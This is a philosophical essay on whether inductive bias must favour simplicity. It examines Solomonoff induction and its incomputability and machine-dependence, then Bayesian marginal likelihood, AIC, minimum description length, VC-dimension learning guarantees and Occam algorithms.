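A reasoner can often do without a preference for simplicity when interpreting a survey or making a medical decision. The survey range is informative because a share must lie between 0 and 1 and most people have responded. But a scientist who sees 1, 2, 4, 8 and reports every continuation that fits would have to report every number as a possible next term, since some polynomial passes through those four points and any fifth. Manski acknowledges that his analysis of treatments without assumptions yields nothing when outcomes have no bounds.

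Manski still allows scientists to make assumptions. He and Dominitz call a decision maker who disregards credible information a "nihilist". In discussing Goodman's riddle, Manski writes that a scientist who assumes that physical properties are stable over time might reasonably believe that green things will stay green. This assumption is an inductive bias, so he accepts the first claim while rejecting the second. His own standard, credibility, is no more precise than simplicity, and he admits that it may be impossible to define.

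Physicists expect emeralds to stay green because of what they know about light and crystals, and nobody expects deciduous leaves to stay green through autumn. These examples count against a reply that a defender of Occam's razor could make, that stability over time is just simplicity under another name.

Partial identification also works best once someone has listed the possibilities. In Manski's example from climate science, several dozen groups each run their own climate model. Nobody has shown which model is best, so he and two colleagues propose choosing policies that do reasonably well under all the credible ones. But climate scientists had already narrowed an unlimited number of possible models to a few dozen before that analysis could begin.

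A scientist looking for a new theory has to narrow down the hypotheses and then decide which to test first. If a thousand hypotheses fit the data and there is money for ten experiments, reporting all thousand does not settle which experiments to run. The scientist has to rank the hypotheses somehow, though not necessarily by simplicity. *Against Occam's Razor* proposes ranking models by how easy they are to work with, and suggests that the razor succeeds mainly because simple models are usually easy to work with. If that is right, scientists have good reason to test simple hypotheses early, even if they are no more likely to be true.

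## Solomonoff's prior and whether it justifies Occam's razor

The most ambitious simplicity prior is the one Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It covers every pattern a computer could generate, so a reasoner who adopted it would not need a new prior for each science. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) traces the idea to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted logic alone to fix how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Solomonoff tried to get the same result from the theory of computation.

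### Random programs

Imagine a machine that reads a program one bit at a time and prints 0s and 1s, which it can never erase. If a fair coin toss determines each bit of the program, some outputs are much more likely than others.

A toy machine might have only three behaviours. If the program begins with 0, the machine copies the later coin tosses to its output, so the output is random. If it begins with 10, the machine prints 010101… for ever. If it begins with 11, the machine prints only 0s. The probabilities of these behaviours are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, or 2^−length, where the length is the number of bits needed to select the behaviour. Each behaviour is a hypothesis about the data, and its probability is its prior.

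Suppose the output so far is 01. The machine selects random copying and then prints 01 with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. It selects alternation, which always starts with 01, with probability 1/4. The 1 rules out the all-0s hypothesis, so the total is 3/8. The same sum for the output 010 is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 5/16 divided by 3/8, or 5/6. After eight alternating bits, this probability is 0.996.

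Solomonoff used a universal computer U in place of the toy machine. A program for U begins with a code for the machine that U should imitate, and the rest is that machine's input. Hypothesis i, whose code has L(i) bits, gets the weight w(i) = 2^−L(i). If ν(i, x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to data beginning with x, the Solomonoff prior M gives x the probability

M(x) = w(1) ν(1, x) + w(2) ν(2, x) + …

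and the probability that the next bit is b is M(xb) / M(x). Statisticians call such a weighted sum a mixture. The pool includes deterministic laws and random processes, and it contains every predictor that anyone could program. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that a hypothesis can also gain weight by having many programs, so a short description is not the only way to a high prior.

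### The most a bad prior can cost

The main theorem about M extends the earlier bound of −log₂ w bits from the true hypothesis to every predictor in the pool, and it has a very short proof. A forecaster's loss is again −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the total loss on x is −log₂ of the probability of x. M(x) is a sum in which no term is negative, so it is at least as large as any single term:

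M(x) ≥ w(i) ν(i, x)

Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(i, x) − log₂ w(i)

The left side is M's total loss, and the right side is predictor i's total loss plus −log₂ of its initial weight. The bound holds for every predictor in the pool and every sequence, even if no hypothesis in the pool is true.

M's total loss can therefore exceed that of a predictor with weight 2^−100 by at most 100 bits, however long the data. Over a million forecasts, that averages at most 0.0001 bits per forecast. If the predictor is always certain and always right, M can give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, since each such forecast adds at least one bit to M's loss. The bound does not restrict when the losses occur, so they could all fall on the first 100 forecasts.

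### Why nobody can run it

To calculate M(x), one has to know which programs print x. A computer can run all the programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^−length to a running total whenever one of them prints x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). But a program that has run for a long time without printing x might still print it later. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify the programs that never will, so there is no general way to tell how close the running total is to M(x).

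In a 1963 argument against Carnap, Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor, however clever its algorithm, can eventually forecast every computable sequence correctly.

For any computable predictor p, there is a computable sequence that p fails to predict. At each step, p assigns probabilities to the next bit given the bits so far, and the next bit is whichever one p gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The bit that occurs never has a probability above 1/2 under p, so p never learns the sequence, and its log loss is at least one bit per step. The sequence is computable because a program can run p and choose the less likely bit each time, and that program predicts the sequence perfectly.

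Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1 after n bits of which k were 1s. The sequence that defeats it always continues with the bit to which the rule gives the lower probability, or with 0 if there is a tie. The first forecast is 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The forecast is then 1/3, so the second bit is 1. That brings the forecast back to 1/2, so the third bit is 0. The resulting sequence is 010101…, which has an obvious pattern.

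A designer can add alternation to the pool, but another sequence will defeat the improved predictor. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) observe in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that systematically adding many such predictors takes far more computing time and still leaves sequences on which the loss is unbounded. M is exempt from Putnam's argument only because it is not computable.

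### Hypotheses that can fall silent

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg presents the rigorous version of Solomonoff's method, which Leonid Levin worked out around 1970, as an attempt to get round this obstacle. Functions on whole numbers illustrate the idea more simply. Suppose an algorithm could list all the programs that give an answer for every input, and call the functions they compute f₁, f₂ and so on. The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would then be computable for every n, so it should be on the list, but it differs from every function there. An algorithm can list all programs if those that run for ever on some inputs are included. This avoids the contradiction because fₙ(n) may then have no value to add 1 to.

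Levin applied the same idea to probabilities. A hypothesis may print a few bits and then stop. Its probabilities for a next bit of 0 and a next bit of 1 then sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that no further bit appears. Mathematicians call such a hypothesis a semi-measure. It is semi-computable if an algorithm can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below, without necessarily bounding the error. An algorithm can list all the semi-computable semi-measures, and M is one of them. M therefore seems to satisfy a weaker version of both of Putnam's conditions.

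But a forecast is a ratio, M(xb)/M(x), and lower estimates of two numbers do not give a lower estimate of their ratio. Sterkenburg shows that the diagonal argument applies again here. If an algorithm could estimate M's forecasts from below, we could use it to build a sequence. We would write 1s until the algorithm showed that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat these two steps forever. Each run of 1s must end, because a sequence that continued with only 1s would be computable, and M learns every computable sequence. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which M gave a probability below 1/2. M therefore never learns this sequence, which is a contradiction, so no such algorithm exists.

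An algorithm can still converge on M's forecasts, but its estimates may rise and fall along the way. Widening the pool to include every predictor that can be approximated in this weaker way does not escape Putnam's argument, which can be repeated at that level and at every level above it.

In practice, anyone who uses M has to stop the calculation at some point and issue a forecast. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it; otherwise, no machine can follow the method. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. He adds that someone willing to give up computability altogether could use a plain mixture over all computable processes, which is easier to define and gives proper probabilities.

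### A universal prior that expects 15

M also depends on U, and a lemma proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) helps show how much. Shrinking all the weights in any universal mixture by the same factor, then giving some or all of the freed weight to any one semi-computable hypothesis, produces another universal mixture.

Suppose someone writes the cake numbers in binary and gives the cake rule a weight of 0.999, leaving 0.001 for an ordinary Solomonoff prior. After 1, 2, 4, 8, this mixture predicts 15 with a probability of at least 0.999. It still includes every hypothesis in the ordinary prior, each at a thousandth of its original weight, so it can never do more than about 10 bits worse than the ordinary prior. It is therefore an excellent predictor by the theory's standards. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a stronger result, that a universal prior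 can distribute its probability in any way over the sequences of a given finite length.

Solomonoff long considered the dependence on U a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine. Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff later accepted the choice of machine as an unavoidable, subjective way of putting prior information into the method. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find natural machines using a random walk, which is more likely to move from one machine to another if the first can simulate the second with a short program. A stable distribution for this walk would have ranked the machines, but none exists.

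Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, explains why the choice of language matters in science. During ordinary research, scientists share a vocabulary, and it is reasonable to measure the length of a hypothesis in it. A scientific revolution often consists of inventing a vocabulary in which the world has a shorter description. The new theory may be very long in the old language, so a prior based on that language gives it far less probability than it deserves. But scientists can't use the ideal language from the start, because they are still trying to find out which concepts fit nature. Pruss proposes using a language suited to human communication, and defends this choice by appealing to trust in human nature and, ultimately, in a God who loves truth. A reader who rejects that defence could still want an AI's prior to use a human language because people could check it more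 easily, but this gives no assurance that the AI would reason better.

### When the predictor also acts

A bad choice of computer adds only a limited number of bits to a pure predictor's total loss. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose actions. AIXI considers all the computable environments it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No comparable guarantee is possible for AIXI, because its prior affects its actions and therefore what it observes.

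Leike and Hutter show this by constructing a "dogmatic" prior. They take any computable policy, however foolish, and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then mix this environment with an ordinary universal prior in the ratio 1 to 0.01. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects an average future reward of at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01, if it deviates. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects an average future reward above 0.01 from doing so. The two environments look identical while the agent follows the policy, and it never sees what happens after a deviation, so the odds between them stay at 100 to 1.

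In a guessing game with a reward of 1 for each correct bit, the policy might get only every third bit right. The agent's average reward would be 1/3, less than it could get by tossing a coin. The prior that keeps the agent on this policy gives positive weight to every computable environment, including the real one. The computer used to define the prior need not look very strange either. Programs for an ordinary computer need only 7 extra bits to run on it, and its programs need few extra bits to run on an ordinary computer if the policy is simple.

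They also describe an "indifference" prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime. The computer that defines this prior scrambles the agent's actions with random bits from the program, so the agent's observations during its lifetime do not depend on its actions. Every policy is then optimal, including doing nothing.

An AI that chooses its own experiments faces the same problem as AIXI. If its prior makes an experiment look pointless or ruinous, it won't run that experiment, and its other data may never correct the mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter agree that exploration helps, but warn that one agent with a guarantee of this kind has to take actions that it expects to be extremely costly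 or dangerous. A scientist would be right to refuse to run some experiments just to check whether a prior is misleading.

### Two replies that do not fit together

Critics object that the choice of computer is arbitrary and that nobody can run the method. Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the first objection by saying that the resulting differences disappear as data accumulate, because every Solomonoff prior gives positive weight to every other. They answer the second by saying that a computer can run an approximation, for example by stopping each program after a fixed number of steps. Sterkenburg reports an argument by the philosopher Neth that nobody can rely on both answers at once.

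An approximation that runs is a computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence it can never learn to predict. This sequence can differ between approximations. Data washes out the differences between two predictors only if neither gives zero probability to an event that the other gives positive probability. Approximations may not meet that condition, so their disagreements can last forever.

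Sterkenburg points out that any computable method is an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal computer and limit on its resources. Laplace's rule is therefore an approximation, and so is a mixture of Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that bits alternate. On the sequence 010101…, the mixture becomes almost certain of each next bit, while the rule's forecasts stay close to 1/2 however much data it sees.

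Allowing only approximations that agree about what is impossible would rule out some computable patterns in advance, and the method was attractive because it ruled out none. It is also hard to see what would make the incomputable prior an AI's real prior, and its calculations merely estimates of it, since only the estimates affect what a physical machine does.

Even without approximations, the forecasts of different Solomonoff priors are guaranteed to converge only with probability 1, and only under suitable assumptions about how the data arise. Sterkenburg notes that for any two such priors, there are still sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

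### Averaging over computers

If no universal computer is the right one, perhaps a reasoner should average over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) does this with a hyperprior, a prior over universal computers. Each computer supplies a Solomonoff prior, and the hyperprior sets that prior's weight in the average.

Young proves that the priors obtainable by averaging over computers are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors. Suppose one computer gives a hypothesis a weight of 2^−10 and another gives it 2^−30. Weighting each computer by one half produces an average of just over 2^−11, which a third computer could have assigned. Young acknowledges that the arbitrary choice is now the choice of hyperprior, which sets the weight of each computer.

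The construction also applies to collections of separate documents, such as those developers use to train language models. Solomonoff's method predicts a single sequence, and joining the documents into one would add information that is not in them, such as their order. Young's method instead updates the hyperprior on each document, which amounts to adjusting the choice of computer to suit the collection. Its total extra loss, compared with the process that really generated the documents, is at most −log₂ of that process's weight in the hyperprior. If the weight is 2^−100 and there are a million documents, the average extra loss is at most 0.0001 bits per document. This is the same kind of bound as before, applied to the hyperprior, and nobody can run this method either.

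### Whether simplicity does any work

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method of prediction, but it might still explain why simplicity is a good guide to truth. In 2016, Sterkenburg set out an argument for this that many writings on the subject suggest. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors favour data with short descriptions and their forecasts converge to the true probabilities in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to reliable prediction.

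"Essentially every case" here means every case in which a semi-computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg's objection relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, which shows that the predictors obtained by feeding coin tosses to a universal computer are exactly the mixtures that give positive, semi-computable weights to all semi-computable hypotheses. Choosing a computer is thus the same as choosing weights. These predictors share only the assumption that the process is semi-computable, so Sterkenburg concludes that the argument for Occam's razor shows only that they are reliable if that assumption is true.

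The proof of the loss bound supports him. It requires each hypothesis to have a positive weight, so that M(x) is at least w(i) ν(i, x), but it doesn't use program length. If we swap the weights of doubling and the cake rule, the mixture still includes the same hypotheses, and the theorem holds with the new weights. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg calls the property the proof relies on dominance, meaning that the mixture's probability is never below a fixed fraction of the probability assigned by any hypothesis in it. In his view, Occam's razor adds nothing to this explanation. Even choosing the programs by tossing a biased coin would give the same collection of predictors, although a program's probability would no longer depend on its length alone.

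The same explanation applies to Solomonoff induction's success with the confirmation problem, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* lists among the difficulties the method addresses. Under Laplace's rule, after 1,000 black ravens, the next million have only about a 0.1% chance of all being black, and an infinite number have no chance at all. So no amount of evidence can make "all ravens are black" probable. If a learner instead puts a weight of 0.001 on that law and 0.999 on Laplace's rule, a million black ravens give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the law. This improvement comes from giving the law a positive weight, which the learner could have chosen for reasons other than the law's simplicity.

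A defender could reply that the bound is tighter for simpler hypotheses. A hypothesis with a 20-bit program can beat M by at most 20 bits, while one with a 1,000-bit program might beat it by 1,000. This is true, but it supports Occam's razor only if good predictors tend to have short programs on the computer in use, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives a more interesting argument for using length. Suppose each hypothesis gets a weight of 2^−K, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of its number in a list of all the hypotheses. Then for any rival semi-computable system of weights, there is a positive constant c such that every hypothesis has at least c times its weight under the rival system. In this sense, no rival gives a much better bound for any hypothesis. But the same is true if we swap the weights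 of two hypotheses, although the constant may change. The result is therefore no reason to prefer doubling to the cake rule.

The same essay tries to derive Occam's razor from the assumption that a random program, run on a universal computer U, produced our world. Simple worlds are then more probable, "thus justifying Occam's razor". This follows from the assumption, but the Solomonoff prior describes the same random choice of programs on a particular computer, so anyone who doubts the prior can doubt the assumption for the same reasons. The essay concedes that the dependence on U "feels unnatural".

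### Accessibility in place of simplicity

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland wrote their defence with these criticisms in mind. They accept that "simplicity" can stand for any preference. They also reject justifying a bias by its past success, as Goldblum and colleagues do when they point to the structure of real data sets. If each past problem is treated as a single observation, the no-free-lunch counting argument applies again. Unless some assumption links the problems, the old ones give no information about the next.

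In their example, each creature in a population is born with a fixed answer, from 0 to 18, to each of 19 questions. The creatures face one question a day, and only those that answer it correctly survive. After three days, all the survivors have the right answers to three questions. But if every possible set of answers was equally common in the original population, only one survivor in 19 will get the fourth question right. Evolution can pass on a useful bias only if some sets of answers were more common than others to begin with.

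They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility. A predictor is accessible if a short program can find or build it from the information the reasoner already has. For example, an AI with an internet connection can retrieve the text of *Hamlet* with a short command, but not next year's sports results. They represent the available information as a store q that the universal computer can consult, and write M^q for the Solomonoff prior with access to q. Any programming language the reasoner has can go into the store, so the original choice of computer matters less.

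Their main theorem compares M^q with a predictor whose code is p:

loss of M^q − loss of p's predictor ≤ information in p about the data, beyond what is in q, + a constant

The information in p about the data is how many fewer bits M^q would lose on the data if it were also given p. Suppose M^q loses 6,000 bits on a data set, and would lose 5,900 if it were also given p. Then p contains 100 bits of information about the data, and its predictor can beat M^q by at most 100 bits plus a constant that depends only on U. This bound is tighter than the older one when p is long but mostly irrelevant to the data. For example, a program that comes with an endless supply of random bits is infinitely long, so a bound based on its length is useless. But the random bits contain almost no information about the data, so they add almost nothing to the new bound.

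They also prove that no small program can create information about the data. A rival can therefore beat M^q by a wide margin only if its code already contains facts about the data that the reasoner lacks. They claim that nothing the reasoner could realistically have used would have done much better than M^q, not that M^q will predict well. They think this is the justification one should ask for, since no learner can succeed in every possible world.

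This is a much better argument than an appeal to the elegance of short programs, and it explains why nobody should be blamed for failing to match a clairvoyant. But the accessibility of stored information depends on how it is arranged as well as on what it contains. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a library that contains every possible book. Directions to a particular book are as long as the book itself, so the library is useless unless the librarians have put some books on display. Deciding what to display is much like choosing a prior. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that an AI's engineers choose its vantage point, not the AI itself. The engineers still have to make that choice, and the advice to give the AI all the information they have settles only part of it.

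The theorem also does not settle whether the fifth number is 15 or 16. Doubling and the cake rule are both available to anyone with a mathematics library, so M^q will not lose many bits to either in the long run, but that does not help a scientist who has to bet on the next number today.

Running the method is still impossible. Ebtekar and colleagues treat M^q as the limit that real systems can approach as their computing power grows, and recommend aiming for its bound at least when a system has far more computing power than the predictors it competes with. Sterkenburg replies that "approximate Solomonoff induction" is nearly empty as advice, since any computable method approximates it on some computer. He thinks the only suggestion left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" In 2016 he was more hopeful, writing that if every method people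 can design is semi-computable, Solomonoff's predictor might be the best that anyone could do. But the predictor's forecasts are not semi-computable, so by that standard people cannot design it.

### Which of the four claims survives

This discussion strengthens only the first of the four claims, that some inductive bias is unavoidable. The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner must fail in some possible worlds, but they leave open whether those worlds are all too chaotic to matter. Putnam's argument shows that learners also fail in orderly worlds, because every learner that a computer can run fails on some perfectly regular sequence that another program predicts without error.

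Solomonoff's guarantees hold for any positive weights, so his theory does not establish that the bias must favour simplicity, and its newest defenders no longer base their argument on simplicity. The theory also does not show that an AI must have an explicit formal prior, but it does show that such a prior can provide a performance guarantee. For example, a team with a thousand candidate models can give each a weight of one in a thousand, run the mixture on an ordinary computer, and know in advance that its total log loss will exceed the best model's by at most 10 bits. This guarantee requires explicit weights but no measure of simplicity.

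The loss bound gives a limited justification for the prior. For any choice of weights, it caps how much more loss the predictor can incur than each rival in the pool. Whether the pool contains a good predictor, and whether the extra loss is acceptable, depends on the scientific subject.

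## Formal methods that favour simplicity without assuming it

Solomonoff built a preference for short programs into his prior. Other theories are attempts to derive a preference for simplicity from an aim that does not mention it, such as predicting accurately or rarely changing one's mind. Their assumptions need checking, because any of them could reintroduce the preference that the theory was meant to explain.

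### A fair coin and a flexible one

Suppose one model treats a coin as fair, and another treats it as landing heads with an unknown probability θ, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A learner gives the two models equal prior probability and tosses the coin ten times. The fair model gives any particular sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1024. The flexible model's probability for a sequence with h heads and t tails is an average over all the values of θ:

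∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t dθ = h! t! / (h + t + 1)!

Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. For a sequence with five heads it is 1/2772, compared with 1/1024 for the fair coin, so the data favour the fair coin by about 2.7 to 1. For a sequence with nine heads it is 1/110, so the data favour the flexible model by about 9 to 1.

The flexible model includes θ = 0.5, where it fits five heads exactly as well as the fair-coin model. But its probabilities for the 1,024 possible sequences must add up to 1, and it assigns much of that total to lopsided sequences that did not occur. This lowers the probability it gives the observed sequence, without any separate penalty for flexibility. The same effect decided MacKay's comparison of "add 4" with a cubic formula. The advantage grows with the amount of data, and 500 heads in 1,000 tosses favour the fair coin by about 25 to 1.

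The size of the effect depends on the prior inside the flexible model. The model might say that the coin came from a workshop that makes only two kinds of coin, in equal numbers:

| Possible values of θ in the flexible model | Five heads in ten: odds for the fair coin | Nine heads in ten: odds for the flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 9.3 to 1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 165 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
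| 0.4 or 0.6 | 1.2 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

The equal odds between the models can also be challenged. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, considers a simple theory that can be true in only one way and a complex theory that can be true in k ways. Suppose k is ten, and the evidence rules out nine of the ten ways but fits the tenth as well as it fits the simple theory. If each theory started with a probability of 1/2, the surviving version of the complex theory started with 1/20, so the simple theory is now ten times as probable. If each of the eleven ways started with 1/11, the two are now equally probable. Since a prior cannot treat both the theories and the ways of being true equally, Kelly concludes that a Bayesian can only choose which bias to adopt.

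This objection is right about the general argument. The mathematics of marginal likelihood is correct, but it favours the simple model only because the learner assigned half of the prior probability to a single value of θ. That choice is easy to defend for a coin, since most coins are close to fair. The defence relies on a fact about coins, so it would not apply to a quantity that has no reason to be exactly 0.5.

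### Sharing probability among theories

Hierarchical Bayes applies the same idea to whole theories. The learner first divides its prior among broad theories, then divides each theory's share among the specific hypotheses it allows. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* recommends this method over Solomonoff's prior. If the broad theories get equal shares, a hypothesis from a theory that allows many ends up with less probability than one from a theory that allows few, so simpler theories don't need extra prior weight.

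In the number puzzle, suppose one broad theory is that each number is a fixed multiple of the last, and another is that a cubic formula generates the numbers. With ten permitted starting values and ten permitted multipliers, the first theory has 100 members, so doubling gets 1/100 of that theory's share of the prior probability. The cubic theory has four coefficients with ten permitted values each, which makes 10,000 members, so the cake rule gets 1/10,000 of that theory's share. If the two theories have equal shares, the prior odds favour doubling over the cake rule by 100 to 1.

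But the cake rule also belongs to a much smaller family, the three rules for the most pieces anyone can get by cutting a line, a disc or a solid. It would then get 1/3 of that family's share and would be favoured over doubling by about 33 to 1. The note illustrates this problem with an example from astronomy, where Copernicus's and Ptolemy's systems could count as two theories or as two versions of the single theory that planets move in circles. According to the note, reasonable groupings should still constrain what a learner infers. It suggests dividing the prior evenly over the properties of a theory's fundamental objects, such as the positions and momenta of particles, which would tie simplicity to what a hypothesis posits about the world rather than to the length of its code. The note concedes that nobody has yet turned this suggestion into a formal rule. Until someone does, the prior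 will depend on the choice of grouping, as Solomonoff's depended on the choice of language.

### Paying for adjustable numbers

The Akaike information criterion, which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973, uses no prior at all. It scores a model by how well its best-fitting version explains the data, then subtracts the number of adjustable parameters, k:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version) − k

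The logarithm is natural, and a higher score is better. The fair coin has no adjustable parameter, so its score equals its log-likelihood, which is −6.93 for any ten tosses. On nine heads, the flexible model fits best at θ = 0.9, with a log-likelihood of −3.25. Subtracting 1 for its adjustable parameter gives a score of −4.25, so it wins. On five heads, it fits no better than the fair coin and loses by that 1-point penalty.

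The subtraction corrects for overfitting. A learner who fits θ to a sample also fits the accidents of that sample, so the fit overstates how well the model will predict new data from the same source. In large samples the overstatement averages about one unit per adjustable parameter. Akaike proved that the corrected score is an almost unbiased estimate of predictive accuracy. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used this theorem to argue that simplicity matters because simpler models overfit less. On their account, a scientist who wants accurate predictions should trade fit for simplicity at the rate given by the theorem, but need not believe that simpler models are more probable.

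This is a real reason to prefer simple models, but it can favour one that is known to be false. Suppose the true θ is 0.52 and the learner has ten tosses. An estimate from those tosses will typically be off by about 0.16, whereas the fair model is off by only 0.02, so the fair model usually predicts better even though it is false. Kelly makes this point by imagining that God gives us the true theory, which could still overfit and predict worse than an oversimplified one. He adds that scientists often want the true theory for another purpose, to work out what would happen if somebody intervened.

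The criterion also does not reliably select the simpler model when that model is true. If the coin is fair, the criterion will still select the flexible model about 16% of the time, however many tosses there are, because the deduction stays at 1 while chance keeps moving the proportion of heads slightly away from one half.

Forster and Sober noticed a loophole, which they called the subfamily problem. After seeing nine heads, someone can propose the model "θ is exactly 0.9". It has no adjustable parameters, so it scores −3.25 and beats both of the others. Sterkenburg discusses the same loophole for a related method in the 2026 part of *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. He answers that such guarantees describe how a procedure will probably perform on future data, so they apply only to models chosen before seeing the data. This closes the loophole but leaves the choice of models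 to the scientist. A scientist with good reason to expect 0.9 could have proposed that model in advance without any penalty.

Minimum description length gives similar results by counting bits. The learner prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the description of the model itself. One version uses the marginal likelihood as a code. Any ten tosses then take 10 bits under the fair-coin model. Under the flexible model, a sequence with five heads takes 11.4 bits and one with nine takes 6.8. Because codes and priors correspond, choosing the code means choosing something very like a prior. Grünwald, whom Sterkenburg quotes, defends the method as a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false.

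### A guarantee for small classes

The most careful attempt to derive a preference for simplicity comes from statistical learning theory, the standard mathematics of machine learning. Sterkenburg sets it out in "The core argument", the 2023 part of *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*.

A conservation project, for example, wants a program to decide which underwater photographs show a sea bass. The designers choose a class of classifiers, and the program picks the one that makes the fewest errors on m labelled photographs. The theory assumes that these photographs and all future ones are independent draws from the same unknown distribution, which may take any form.

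The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures the simplicity of a class of classifiers. It is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Classifiers of the form "it is a bass if the object is longer than x" can give one photograph either label. They cannot label two photographs in all four ways, because no threshold makes the shorter object a bass and the longer one not, so their dimension is 1. Classifiers of the form "it is a bass if the length is between x and y" can label two photographs in all four ways, but not three in all eight, so their dimension is 2. The dimension can differ from the number of parameters. A class of sine curves with a single adjustable number has infinite dimension, because any number of cases can be placed so that some curve in the class fits each possible labelling. Unlike description length, the dimension does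 not change when the classifiers are renamed, which is an advantage.

For a class of dimension d, there is a constant c such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

|true error − error on the sample| ≤ c √((d + log(1/δ)) / m)

The classifier with the fewest errors on the sample therefore has a true error within twice that margin of the lowest in the class. If δ is 0.05, a class of dimension 100 needs about eight times as many photographs as a class of dimension 10 to get the same margin. If the dimension is infinite, no method has a guarantee of this kind.

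Sterkenburg argues that one should aim to keep the class simple, because one should aim to have the guarantee and having it requires a simple class. Neither premise requires the truth to be simple, since the bound holds for every distribution, including those on which all simple classifiers do badly. If the class contains no good classifier, the program's choice will probably make many errors on the sample too, and the designers will find out that the class is inadequate.

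The theorem establishes the first premise. The second is open to dispute, because designers should not pursue the guarantee regardless of what else they lose. A class with one classifier has dimension 0 and the tightest bound, but leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg accepts that designers must also use knowledge of the subject to choose a class rich enough to contain a good classifier. The argument supports considering few classifiers but not any particular ones, since only the class has to be simple and a class of two bizarre classifiers would qualify.

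The 2026 part of *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* extends the argument to designers who can't settle on one small class. They list several classes, usually each inside the next, and give class n a weight wₙ, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The program then minimises

error on the sample + c √((dₙ + log(1/wₙ) + log(1/δ)) / m)

so it accepts a worse fit in return for a smaller class. Suppose there are 100 nested classes of dimensions 1 to 100, with equal weights, and δ is 0.05. If the best classifier is in class 25, the margin in the guarantee is about 44% smaller than if the program had treated class 100 as a single class. If the best classifier appears only in class 100, the margin is about 2% larger. Sterkenburg borrows the term "luckiness" for this bargain. Trading fit for simplicity gains a lot if a small class turns out to be good and costs little if it doesn't,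 so a designer with no opinion about the matter can still take it. He admits that he has not proved that every method with such guarantees must make this trade.

The philosopher John Norton holds that a preference for simplicity is only a stand-in for facts about the subject. He would presumably point to the list of classes, because someone has to decide which classifiers go into the early ones, and the list helps only if that person chooses well. The luckiness argument partly answers this by showing that a poor list does limited damage compared with no list, but it doesn't make one list better than another. The weights also behave like a prior over classes, although nobody has to believe them. The preference for small classes follows from wanting a guarantee, but the preference for particular hypotheses inside those classes comes from the designers.

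### Occam algorithms and their opposite

An older theorem seems to go further and favour short individual hypotheses. In 1987 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth defined an Occam algorithm. Given m examples of an unknown rule that takes ℓ bits to describe, the algorithm must quickly find a rule that fits every example and takes at most ℓ^c m^α bits to describe, where c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1. They proved that any such algorithm is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, which means that with enough examples it will very probably find a rule that makes few errors on new cases.

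The proof works by counting rules. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time fits 710 independent examples with probability 0.9^710. There are fewer than 2^101 rules with descriptions of at most 100 bits, so the probability that any bad rule among them fits all the examples is less than 2^101 × 0.9^710, which is under 1%. If an algorithm finds a rule of at most 100 bits that fits, the rule is very probably a good one. Because α is less than 1, the permitted length grows more slowly than the number of examples, so with enough examples a bad rule of the permitted length is unlikely to fit them all.

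Daniel Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, points out that the proof uses the number of rules, not their length. He proves a parallel theorem for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers the same number of rules but picks the most complex ones to consider. The reasoning that supported Occam's razor would therefore also support preferring complexity. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) had already made this point with another example. It numbers all the rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no greater than the sample size. Nearly all of these have very large numbers and very long programs, but there are few of them, so one that fits the data will probably keep working.

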